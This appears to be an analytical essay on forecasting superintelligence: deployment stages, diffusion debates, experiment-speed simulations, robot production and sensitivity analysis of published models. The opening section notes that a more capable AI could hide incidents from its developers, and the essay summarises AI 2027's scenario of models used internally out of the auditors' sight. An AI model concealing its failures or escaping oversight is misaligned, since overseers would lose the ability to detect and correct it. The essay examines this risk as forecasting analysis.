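The decisions also show that the companies have most of the control over these systems today. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord may improve safety, but it doesn't give the government or the public the power to overrule a company that decides to continue.

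Incident records cannot show whether people could control a superintelligence, because they include only the incidents that somebody detected. Suppose developers report nine incidents in a year. If they catch 90% of incidents, about ten occurred. If a more capable system hides so well that they catch only 10%, about 90 occurred. A fall in reported incidents could mean that AI has become more reliable or better at hiding.

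The record also fits all three views about superintelligence. Someone who expects to lose control of it can point to the incidents as early warnings. A supporter of step-by-step alignment can reply that developers caught the problems and have time to fix them. A believer in ordinary institutions can point to the pauses and the new auditors. It would be more informative to know whether developers can predict a new model's failures before testing it. If they can't do that for systems they can still inspect and switch off, we have little reason to trust their predictions about a superintelligence.

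## Assumptions about deployment

A superintelligence affects people outside the company that builds it only when the system or its work reaches them. An analyst therefore needs a date for each effect as well as a date for when the system is built. The gap could be a few days for a cyberattack and decades for a change in how hospitals work.

### Five steps into the world

A capable system can reach the world in five steps:

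1. Internal use: the company's own staff and agents work with the system.
2. Restricted release: the company gives access to chosen customers or officials, or gives everyone a version with some abilities blocked.
3. Public release: anyone can use the system, usually for a fee.
4. Adoption by organisations: firms, hospitals and ministries change how they work in order to use it.
5. Physical production: factories, laboratories and builders turn its designs into objects.

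The first step is internal deployment and the next three are external deployment. The steps don't have to come in this order. A company could pay a factory to build robots designed by a system it never released. Agents can also affect outsiders by accident while their developer is still testing them, as happened in 2026.

| Effect | What it needs at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Internal use |
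| New mathematical proofs | Internal use, if the company publishes them |
| Better cyber defence at a few large firms | Restricted release |
| New apps written by amateurs | Public release |
| Higher productivity across the economy | Adoption by organisations |
| A new drug in pharmacies | Laboratory work, trials and manufacturing |
| A robot workforce | Physical production on a very large scale |

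Cotra's milestones for AI production, described earlier, also need the last step.

The delay between internal and public use can be long. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and the public gets it in mid-2028. By then the copies of Agent-5, running at 200 times human speed, have interacted with one another for the equivalent of about a century. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as external deployment, so the institute knows nothing about the most important models. A real agreement with the same wording would also fail to cover models used only internally.

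A company short of chips has another reason to keep its best model to itself, because chips that are serving customers can't run experiments. OpenBrain's first public version of Agent-3 is a smaller copy that costs a tenth as much to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the company designed it this way to leave enough computing power for internal work.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

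OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, shows that the steps can be hard to separate. In September 2026 OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk, and two days later it started the rollout with a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, OpenAI promised access to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days".

The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Astra therefore went from restricted to public release within days for most office work, but its use for hacking stayed restricted. A forecast question about the "release" of such a model should specify the abilities as well as the model.

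A restricted release can still have large effects. If ten companies that run much of the internet used a restricted model to repair their software, billions of people would be safer without using the model themselves. Access to the model's abilities may not stay restricted, though, because a competitor can release a model with the same abilities and fewer safeguards.

### Why AI research needs only the first step

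Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation in the rest of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds are severe, AI improves a little and automates a little more of the economy, the proceeds fund further improvement, and this cycle takes decades to produce superintelligence.

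If only the second kind is severe, superintelligence could arrive while most of the economy looks much as it did before. The developers wouldn't need anyone's permission to use their own model, and they know best how to use it. A forecaster who expects hospitals to take 20 years to adopt AI therefore can't conclude from that that superintelligence is 20 years away.

The two kinds of bottleneck are connected, however, because developers pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue, and both depend on customers. If investment stopped growing, progress would be about 62% as fast, based on the growth factors given earlier. Very slow adoption could therefore delay superintelligence by years rather than decades.

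### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for long delays. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

The paper *AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, building a research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. On this account, most advances in generative AI up to 2025 were inventions. In slides with the same title as the paper, Narayanan adds that there is a "big gap between models and products",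 because testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from 2025, quotes much of their evidence:

- They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.
- A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.
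- AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop but took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let a bad driver practise on millions of real roads.
- In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. The argument concerns the speed of AI's effects, so a new model's performance doesn't confirm or refute it. In a later guide on the AI as Normal Technology website, they said that readers who adopted their view after the disappointment over GPT-5 might have misunderstood it.

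### Their doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also have three objections to the concept of superintelligence, as quoted and summarised in the AI Futures Project's reply. The first is that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and cannot be measured on a single scale. The second is that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which can come from tools and institutions as well as from intelligence. The third is that AI may not get far beyond the best humans except in simple settings such as chess, where there are few sources of error.

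The AI Futures Project jokes in reply to the first objection that, by the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a person, because a long thin snake might be larger than a person in one sense and smaller in another. Yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can rank him against Einstein.

This is a good answer for a system far beyond human ability, but a forecast is about when AI crosses a boundary, and comparisons are awkward near that boundary. The objection is strongest against a single universal score and has little force against a definition that specifies the system's opponents and tests it on 40 families of tasks.

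A superintelligence without money, tools or permission to act would probably have little effect, so a scenario should state its assumptions about authority and deployment separately from its definition of superintelligence. Ability still matters, since a smarter system may do more with the same tools.

The prediction about limits has held up less well, given the mathematical results of 2026. It could still be correct for areas such as economic policy, where feedback is slower and noisier than in mathematics.

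### AI that does the work of adoption

The AI Futures Project's first reply to the argument about diffusion is that the most eager adopters set the pace, so they are the ones to watch rather than careful institutions. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals hadn't found a good AI tool for sepsis. A doctor can consult a chatbot much as she would a colleague, without waiting for the hospital to buy and install anything. The scenario in *AI 2027* likewise depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces.

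The second reply is that a sufficiently good AI could do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting a new system to old databases, rewriting procedures, training staff and filling in forms for the regulator. A superintelligence might also persuade officials to remove some of the rules.

This reply is strong for work and weak for waiting. Suppose a hospital needs five years to adopt a system (all these figures are invented): four years of integration, training and paperwork, and one year in which a regulator watches how patients fare. If AI does the first part ten times faster, adoption takes

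$$\frac{4}{10} + 1 = 1.4 \text{ years}.$$

If the proportions are the other way round, with one year of work and four of observation, adoption takes 4.1 years. Two analysts who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore give estimates of adoption time that differ threefold.

The AI Futures Project also questions whether learning has to be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. AI has needed far more examples than a person does, but the AI Futures Project expects future systems to need fewer. That would make training an AI driver much faster. It would do less to speed up proving to a regulator that the driver causes fewer than one death in a hundred million miles, because measuring the rate of such a rare event takes a great many miles of driving.

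### What the 2026 data show

Three sets of figures bear on the dispute.

The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in another 56 months. If adoption instead followed an S-shaped curve, as it often does, it would reach 50% in about 40 months, based on the same two figures. Either pace looks normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

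But the Census count of firms doesn't measure how much each one uses AI. Over roughly the same period, the AI companies' revenue was growing 8-fold a year on Todd's figures, or about 4-fold in eight months, while the number of American firms using AI grew only 1.2-fold. Most of the extra revenue must have come from other customers or from heavier use by firms that already had AI.

McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Earnings may rise once companies have reorganised around the agents, or the agents may be speeding up work that was never holding the companies back.

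Software offers the clearest test, because AI is good at coding and nobody needs a regulator's approval to publish an app. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows what might explain the difference. Suppose coding used to take a fraction $f$ of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast without affecting anything else. Releases then speed up by

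$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/2.8},$$

which equals 1.3 when $f$ is about 0.36. On these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The other 64% of the time goes on deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have been worthless.

These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole. Adoption is spreading steadily, and large gains in one task lead to smaller gains for customers even where the law imposes no delay. The findings don't refute the AI Futures Project's second reply, because it concerns AI that can also do the remaining 64%. If that kind of AI is arriving, releases should start to catch up with coding activity. Downloads might still lag, since people have limited time to use new software.

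The data provide the least information about AI companies, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there a good deal. So a forecaster could reasonably assume fast internal use and slow outside adoption in the same scenario.

### Luuk's simulation

Slow experiments can delay AI's effects even when every organisation is eager to adopt it. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how much intelligence speeds up discovery when it can't speed up the experiments. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where experiments are known to be slow.

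In the simulation, published in November, an agent faces a pool of untested hypotheses and tests one at a time. A fraction $r$ of them are productive and the rest lead nowhere. The agent's intelligence is a number $\beta$ from 0 to 1. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1 - \beta)\,r,$$

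and the speed advantage of an agent with intelligence $\beta_1$ over a less intelligent one with $\beta_2$ is

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_1)}{\pi(\beta_2)}.$$

Take a superintelligent agent with $\beta$ of 0.9 and an ordinary one with 0.1. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the advantage is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.91}{0.19} \approx 4.8.$$

As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises toward an upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If every hypothesis is productive, the advantage disappears, because a random choice is as likely to succeed as a clever one.

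The full simulation adds some structure. Agents can test certain hypotheses only after confirming others, and nine in ten candidates are sure to be useless. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In the versions with authorisation delays, ten important steps also need approval, which makes them take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. The average times to completion were:

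| Setting | Ordinary agent (0.1) | Superintelligent agent (0.9) | Perfect agent (1.0) | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect agent needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This near-hundredfold gap comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that physical tests are a hundred times slower. But the simulation also shows that a large advantage over people doesn't imply fast progress. In the physical setting, the superintelligent agent is nearly nine times as fast as the ordinary one, yet it still takes longer than the ordinary agent does in the digital setting.

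Luuk concludes that authorisation delays burden superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital setting, they make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms the delays add less time for the superintelligent agent (41 units) than for the ordinary one (56 units), and it still finishes far ahead. Mandatory approvals would give people time to react to a superintelligence, but they wouldn't stop it from outpacing everyone else who had to get the same approvals.

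### Can intelligence shorten an experiment?

The simulation assumes that greater intelligence never makes a test quicker or unnecessary. Luuk calls this the model's strongest structural commitment. He defends it by pointing out that a new testing method is itself a hypothesis, which somebody has to check at the usual speed. He concedes that tests could be much faster after that check, and that the model leaves this out.

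The omission matters a great deal. At 100 units per test, the superintelligent agent's 979 units amount to about 9.8 tests. Suppose it first spends 300 units building and checking an instrument that cuts each later test from 100 units to 20 (invented figures). Its total is then

$$300 + 9.8 \times 20 \approx 496 \text{ units},$$

and its advantage over the ordinary agent, which never thinks of the instrument, is about 18. That is twice the supposed maximum. Good theory or simulation could have a similar effect by settling some hypotheses without a test.

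How far this is possible depends on the field, so a forecaster would do better to set the length and number of tests for each field than to use one constant for all of them.

The ceiling of 9 also depends on giving ordinary researchers a $\beta$ of 0.1, which Luuk chose without measuring it. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. All the agents work through the same list of hypotheses and end up knowing roughly the same things, so intelligence only changes how soon they learn them. The model can't include a system that thinks of hypotheses no human ever would, which is much of what people mean by superintelligence.

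Luuk's figures are a reason not to assume that a superintelligence will have a cure or a new material ready within days, but they shouldn't serve as an upper limit on its speed.

### A million robots a month

Physical production is the slowest step in most accounts, and *AI 2027* depicts it as very fast. In the race ending, superintelligences direct special economic zones in America and China, which produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. If this economy were fully autonomous, it would double in about a year.

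Kokotajlo and Lifland base the figure on the conversion of car factories to tank and aircraft production in the Second World War, and assume that superintelligent managers could do something similar about five times as fast. In notes to the slowdown ending, which also has a robot boom, they explain that their total covers every new kind of robot, including many that can't move around and are closer to machine tools.

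For comparison, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the world's output in 2025 for Epoch AI:

| Type | Output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 |
| Drones | 16 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million |

Whether a million robots a month is a lot depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes about four million a month if vacuum cleaners and drones count, but twelve million humanoids a year would be 750 times the output of 2025. The fairest comparison is probably with humanoids, quadrupeds and arms together. On current trends, their combined output would be around 1.4 million a year by the end of 2027, so it would have to grow almost ninefold during 2028 to match the scenario. Synthetic rubber production in the United States, the fastest wartime case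 that Denain and Rivière list, grew 4.65-fold a year.

Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids the world could make if a huge surge in demand began at the end of 2027, which is also when superintelligence arrives in the race ending of *AI 2027*. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. So if the robots were humanoids, *AI 2027* would reach in one year a production rate that they consider optimistic for three years.

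Most of the difference comes from the time needed to build factories and the limited supply of reducers, the precise gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The current supply of reducers would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 12 million a year would take 24 times the current supply of the scarcest types.

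Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their estimates don't refute the scenario. A superintelligence might design a robot that needs fewer reducers or find a quicker way to make them. It would also have to improve the robots' software, since Denain and Rivière assume general manual ability and robots in 2025 fell far short of that. A reader who accepts a million robots a month by the end of 2028 is relying almost entirely on the fivefold speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

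Their doubling time has weaker support. They point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests that a robot economy could copy itself about as fast. But the factory depends on steelworks, chip plants, mines and power stations, which would all have to double too.

### Large effects without superintelligence

Dramatic events in a scenario may not require superintelligence, although writers often delay them until it arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that limited systems can create serious control problems without surpassing people in every domain, if people deploy them widely enough or let them make important decisions. Luuk makes the related point that mediocre rulers have done enormous harm because they commanded armies and budgets.

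Scale alone can make an ordinary system important. If a hypothetical program wrongly rejects 1% of loan applications and one bank uses it for 10,000 applications a year, it harms 100 people. If every bank uses it, for 50 million applications a year in total, it harms 500,000 people, and they can't go to a bank that uses a different program.

A single conversation could also matter. The AI Futures Project notes that four popular chatbots, asked how to set tariffs, recommended much the same odd formula that the Trump administration appeared to have used in 2025. The government denied that it had used AI, and the resemblance doesn't prove otherwise. But if an official did take the formula from a chatbot, a few minutes of use, too brief to stand out in a survey of working hours, affected world trade.

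Scenarios can also combine very capable AI with modest effects on ordinary life. In *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027, two months before superintelligence. Yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year, partly because AI has created new jobs. A collection such as the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, whose scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, therefore needs an assumption about deployment in every scenario, including those in which AI never becomes superintelligent.

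## Testing which assumptions change the outcome

An analyst may make dozens of assumptions about compute, control and deployment, most of which will barely affect the result. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see how much the result changes, shows which few deserve more work.

### The procedure

1. Name one outcome, such as the year in which most large organisations use superintelligence. An assumption can decide one outcome and have no effect on another.
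2. List the assumptions behind it, including the ones nobody usually states, such as that there will be no war over Taiwan.
3. Give each assumption a central value and a range. The ends should mean the same thing throughout, for example a one-in-ten chance that the truth lies below the range and a one-in-ten chance that it lies above.
4. Vary the assumptions singly, holding the rest at their central values. The swing is the difference between the results at the two ends of the range.
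5. Vary them together, since two assumptions may reinforce or offset each other.
6. Drop combinations that contradict themselves, and write down why.
7. For the assumptions with the largest swings, choose signs to watch. A useful sign is much more likely at one end of the range than at the other.

### Nine years to wide use

Suppose a forecaster expects an automated coder in 3 years, superintelligence 2 years after that, and wide use 4 years later still. Wide use then arrives in 9 years. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

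| Assumption | Central value | Range | Wide use arrives in | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to an automated coder | 3 | 1.5 to 8 | 7.5 to 14 years | 6.5 |
| Years from there to superintelligence | 2 | 0.5 to 10 | 7.5 to 17 years | 9.5 |
| Years from there to wide use | 4 | 1 to 15 | 6 to 20 years | 14 |

Deployment matters most for the date of wide effects. If the forecaster only wants the date of superintelligence, the last row doesn't apply and the second row has the largest swing.

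The ranking depends as much on the forecaster's ranges as on the facts, so overconfidence about an assumption makes it look less important. When the result is a simple sum, an assumption's swing equals the width of its range. A forecaster who felt sure that wide use would take between 2 and 8 years would get a swing of 6 years and conclude that deployment mattered least.

One way to vary all three assumptions at once is to give each low value a 25% chance, each central value 50% and each high value 25%. If the three are independent, the median wait for wide use is 12.5 years instead of 9, because each delay can exceed its central value by more than it can fall below it. If they always move together, so that all are low, all central or all high, the median is 9 years again, but the chance of wide use within five years rises from 8% to 25%, and the chance of a 33-year wait rises from under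 2% to 25%.

Real forecasts have this problem too. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, 17% of simulations had a feedback loop in research taste at least as strong as the one in the older *AI 2027* model. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder (an earlier milestone, similar to the automated coder) in 2027, the share was 35%, according to the AI Futures Project. In the model, an earlier superhuman coder tends to come with a faster takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure this would hold in reality, because a late takeoff would start with far more chips.

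The order of the stages is also an assumption, and changing the ranges in the table does not test it. If organisations start adapting when the automated coder arrives, the last two stages overlap and wide use takes 3 + 4 = 7 years. Superintelligence then delays wide use only if it arrives more than 4 years after the automated coder, and its swing falls from 9.5 to 6, below that of the automated coder.

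### Who directs the first superintelligence

Now take a different outcome: whether the developer's executives will direct the first superintelligence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the system follows orders at all and a 30% chance that a government takes over the project first. If the two are independent, the executives direct it with probability

$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.49.$$

A government directs it with probability 0.21, and with probability 0.30 nobody does. Suppose also that governments are likelier to step in if they have longer to prepare, with a 10% chance if superintelligence is 2 years away and 50% if it is 18 years away. (These figures are invented too.)

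| Assumption | Range | Chance that executives direct it | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government takes over first | 10% to 80% | 63% to 14% | 49 points |
| The system follows orders | 30% to 90% | 21% to 63% | 42 points |
| Years to superintelligence | 2 to 18 | 63% to 35% | 28 points |
| Years from there to wide use | 1 to 15 | 49% | None |

The assumption that mattered most for wide effects no longer changes the outcome, because the outcome is settled before wide use begins. The two assumptions about control now change it most, and the date matters only because it affects how much time governments have. An analyst working on this question would learn more from studying a government's emergency powers than from studying how hospitals buy software.

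### Counting a delay twice

Some definitions of superintelligence already include effects on the world. Suppose the forecaster in the first example adopts a definition that requires AI to run most factories with robots, and estimates that a system will meet it in 9 years. Adding another 4 years for wide use, for a total of 13, would be double counting, because the 9 years already include the time needed for wide use.

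Counting deployment time twice also distorts the sensitivity test. If deployment takes 15 years instead of 4, the forecast date should be 11 years later, but double counting makes it 22 years later.

Definitions based on economic output can also lead forecasters to double-count adoption delays. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gives this method some weight as a rough guide to when AGI arrives. Companies earn revenue only when customers use their products, so the 2031 date already includes years of adoption, and a forecast that added a separate adoption delay to it would count that time twice.

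### What moves the published forecasts

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and a handful of them do most of the work. The date of the automated coder is most sensitive to three, all concerning METR's time horizon:

- how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before
- how long a doubling takes now
- how long a horizon an automated coder needs

The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other parameters could extend that period beyond six and a half years, including how much research slows when a company has a tenth of the compute for experiments.

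Changing the first parameter on the list could by itself move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. The other parameters can offset this delay. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, switching from an accelerating trend to a steady one delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it back to 2030.

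Kwa suspects that nobody can define time horizons well enough to pin that parameter down, so he built a model without them. It has eight parameters. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, $f$, depends on effective compute $E$ as follows:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\text{half}}}\right)^{v}$$

Here $E_{\text{half}}$ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and $v$ controls how quickly more compute turns into more automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the left side by 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. Kwa lets $1/v$ range from 1.5 to 4.2, so this factor ranges from about 1,000 to about 240 million.

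By Kwa's figures, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in early 2026 and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

In the full model, automation also speeds up research, and growth in chips and staff slows after 2029. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Both $v$ and how much harder software gets to improve as it advances have large effects on this date. It moves past 2036 only if both parameters are unfavourable or $1/v$ exceeds about 3.6. The split between labour and compute hardly matters, because both grow quickly.

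METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about these two exceptions, but neither is among the eight parameters, so the sensitivity analysis couldn't test how much they matter. The note's agreement with the AI Futures Model is also not fully independent, because Kwa based his model on that one and his assumptions about compute after 2030 approximate the ones it uses.

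The structure of a model can matter more than its inputs. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later, with each model's parameters at their median values. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before that milestone. About one year each came from new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and counting the compute that experiments use. The project says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

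Kokotajlo also listed the signs he would watch. Revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and twofold or less to later ones. To see how far such a sign should move a forecast, suppose that fourfold growth has a 60% chance if the automated coder is less than three years away and 30% otherwise (invented figures). A forecaster who thought the two cases equally likely should then raise the chance of the early date to

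$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.3} \approx 67\%.$$

He most wanted a reliable trend in coding uplift. He expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and thought arguments about how to model them mattered more.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, explored the same topic without giving dates or probabilities. It built its 2025 scenarios using morphological analysis, in which an analyst lists the main uncertainties, gives each a few possible states and considers every combination.

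CFG started with 25 uncertainties and kept nine, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible:

- whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks
- whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- whether a known method keeps very capable systems aligned
- whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
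- whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors
- whether powerful models are freely available to download
- whether the United States and China are in an escalating AI race
- whether a binding international agreement limits AI development

CFG dropped mass uptake and job losses from the original list because they follow largely from what AI can do. That is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it makes it harder to use the scenarios to see what would happen if equally capable AI spread slowly.

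Each of the nine is either true or false, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. CFG then ruled out groups of them, such as those with an AI race between governments in worlds where AI can't speed up research, because it thought neither country would treat AI as urgent enough. That is debatable, since governments can race towards something they only expect. Applied strictly, the four exclusions CFG describes leave 210 combinations. Its researchers then used judgement, with feedback from a group of 20 experts, to reduce those to about ten storylines.

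The yes-or-no format also hides differences of degree. The AI Futures Project estimates that by November 2026, AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In CFG's scheme, that still counts as a "no", the same as if AI gave no help.

The result was five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, an American company stakes its future on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave and people gradually put existing AI to good use. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research group removes that model's guardrails, which sets off a wave of automated hacking.

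The two endings start from the same events, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training run, because the second also requires the rival to publish its model and the guardrails to fail. A cleaner test would add a third ending in which the run succeeds and the guardrails hold.

### Four sets of assumptions

The UK Government Office for Science used the same method in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). It built five scenarios for 2030 from uncertainties about capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. They range from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which one system may be too general to test for every use. The table compares these five with CFG's scenarios and the AI Futures Project's two.

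| Scenarios | Definition of superintelligence | Compute | Control | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year | Depends on a committee's vote | Inside the company first; in the race ending, a million robots a month by the end of 2028 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The same, but governments delay it until 2040 | Governments cap it with tradeable permits | US–China agreement and open research | Expert-level AIs double in number once or twice a year |
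| CFG | No threshold; asks whether AI makes AI research three times as fast | The largest training run grows 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year at first, then more slowly | Varies, through alignment, guardrails, rivalry and a treaty | Follows from the other assumptions |
| UK government | No threshold; capability varies | No single growth rate | Varies, through safety and ownership | Varies as an uncertainty of its own |

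The sets of scenarios answer different questions because they hold different assumptions fixed. *AI 2027* varies a decision about control, while *Plan A* assumes an agreement and explores its consequences. The official and CFG scenarios can't be used to forecast a date for superintelligence because neither set defines superintelligence.

CFG's compute figures also matter less than one might expect. Even in Plateau, the largest models of mid-2026 use more than 100 times the training compute of GPT-4. Progress stalls in that scenario because extra compute stops producing gains, and CFG warns that compute and capability don't vary together across its scenarios.

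### Mistaking detail for likelihood

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it less probable but can make it more believable to readers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be likelier than a break in relations for any reason.

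A long scenario has many such steps. If it has ten, and each has, say, an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening.

Readers of a collection of scenarios may also wrongly assume that every ending is equally likely. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it. It also left out worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers than worlds with misuse. Counting CFG's endings would therefore make open models look more dangerous than CFG believes they are.

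### Ranges that are too narrow

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and a model can make the problem worse by making those ranges look precise. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2062. In his own forecast, he moved that date to 2085 and the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Both changes made the forecast later, but AI's effect on research in late 2026 then exceeded almost everything the model had predicted.

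Where the evidence is weak, the range should be wide, even wider than is comfortable. In their model for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Forecasters can check whether their ranges are wide enough by recording how often results fall outside them. If the ranges are meant to contain the truth eight times in ten and five out of ten results fall outside them, the next set should be wider.

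### A curve that reaches infinity

Using wide ranges for the inputs doesn't help if the form of the model fixes the answer. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal went through the code for the forecasts behind *AI 2027* and found an example of this (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025).

The model extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. One version, which got about 40% of the probability, assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

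$$T \times \frac{1 - (1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

months. However large $n$ is, the total never exceeds $T/\alpha$. With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started.

The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach ten years of human work, the threshold Lifland used, from two starting points. One is the model's 15 minutes, and the other is 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter.

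| Trend | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 234 months |
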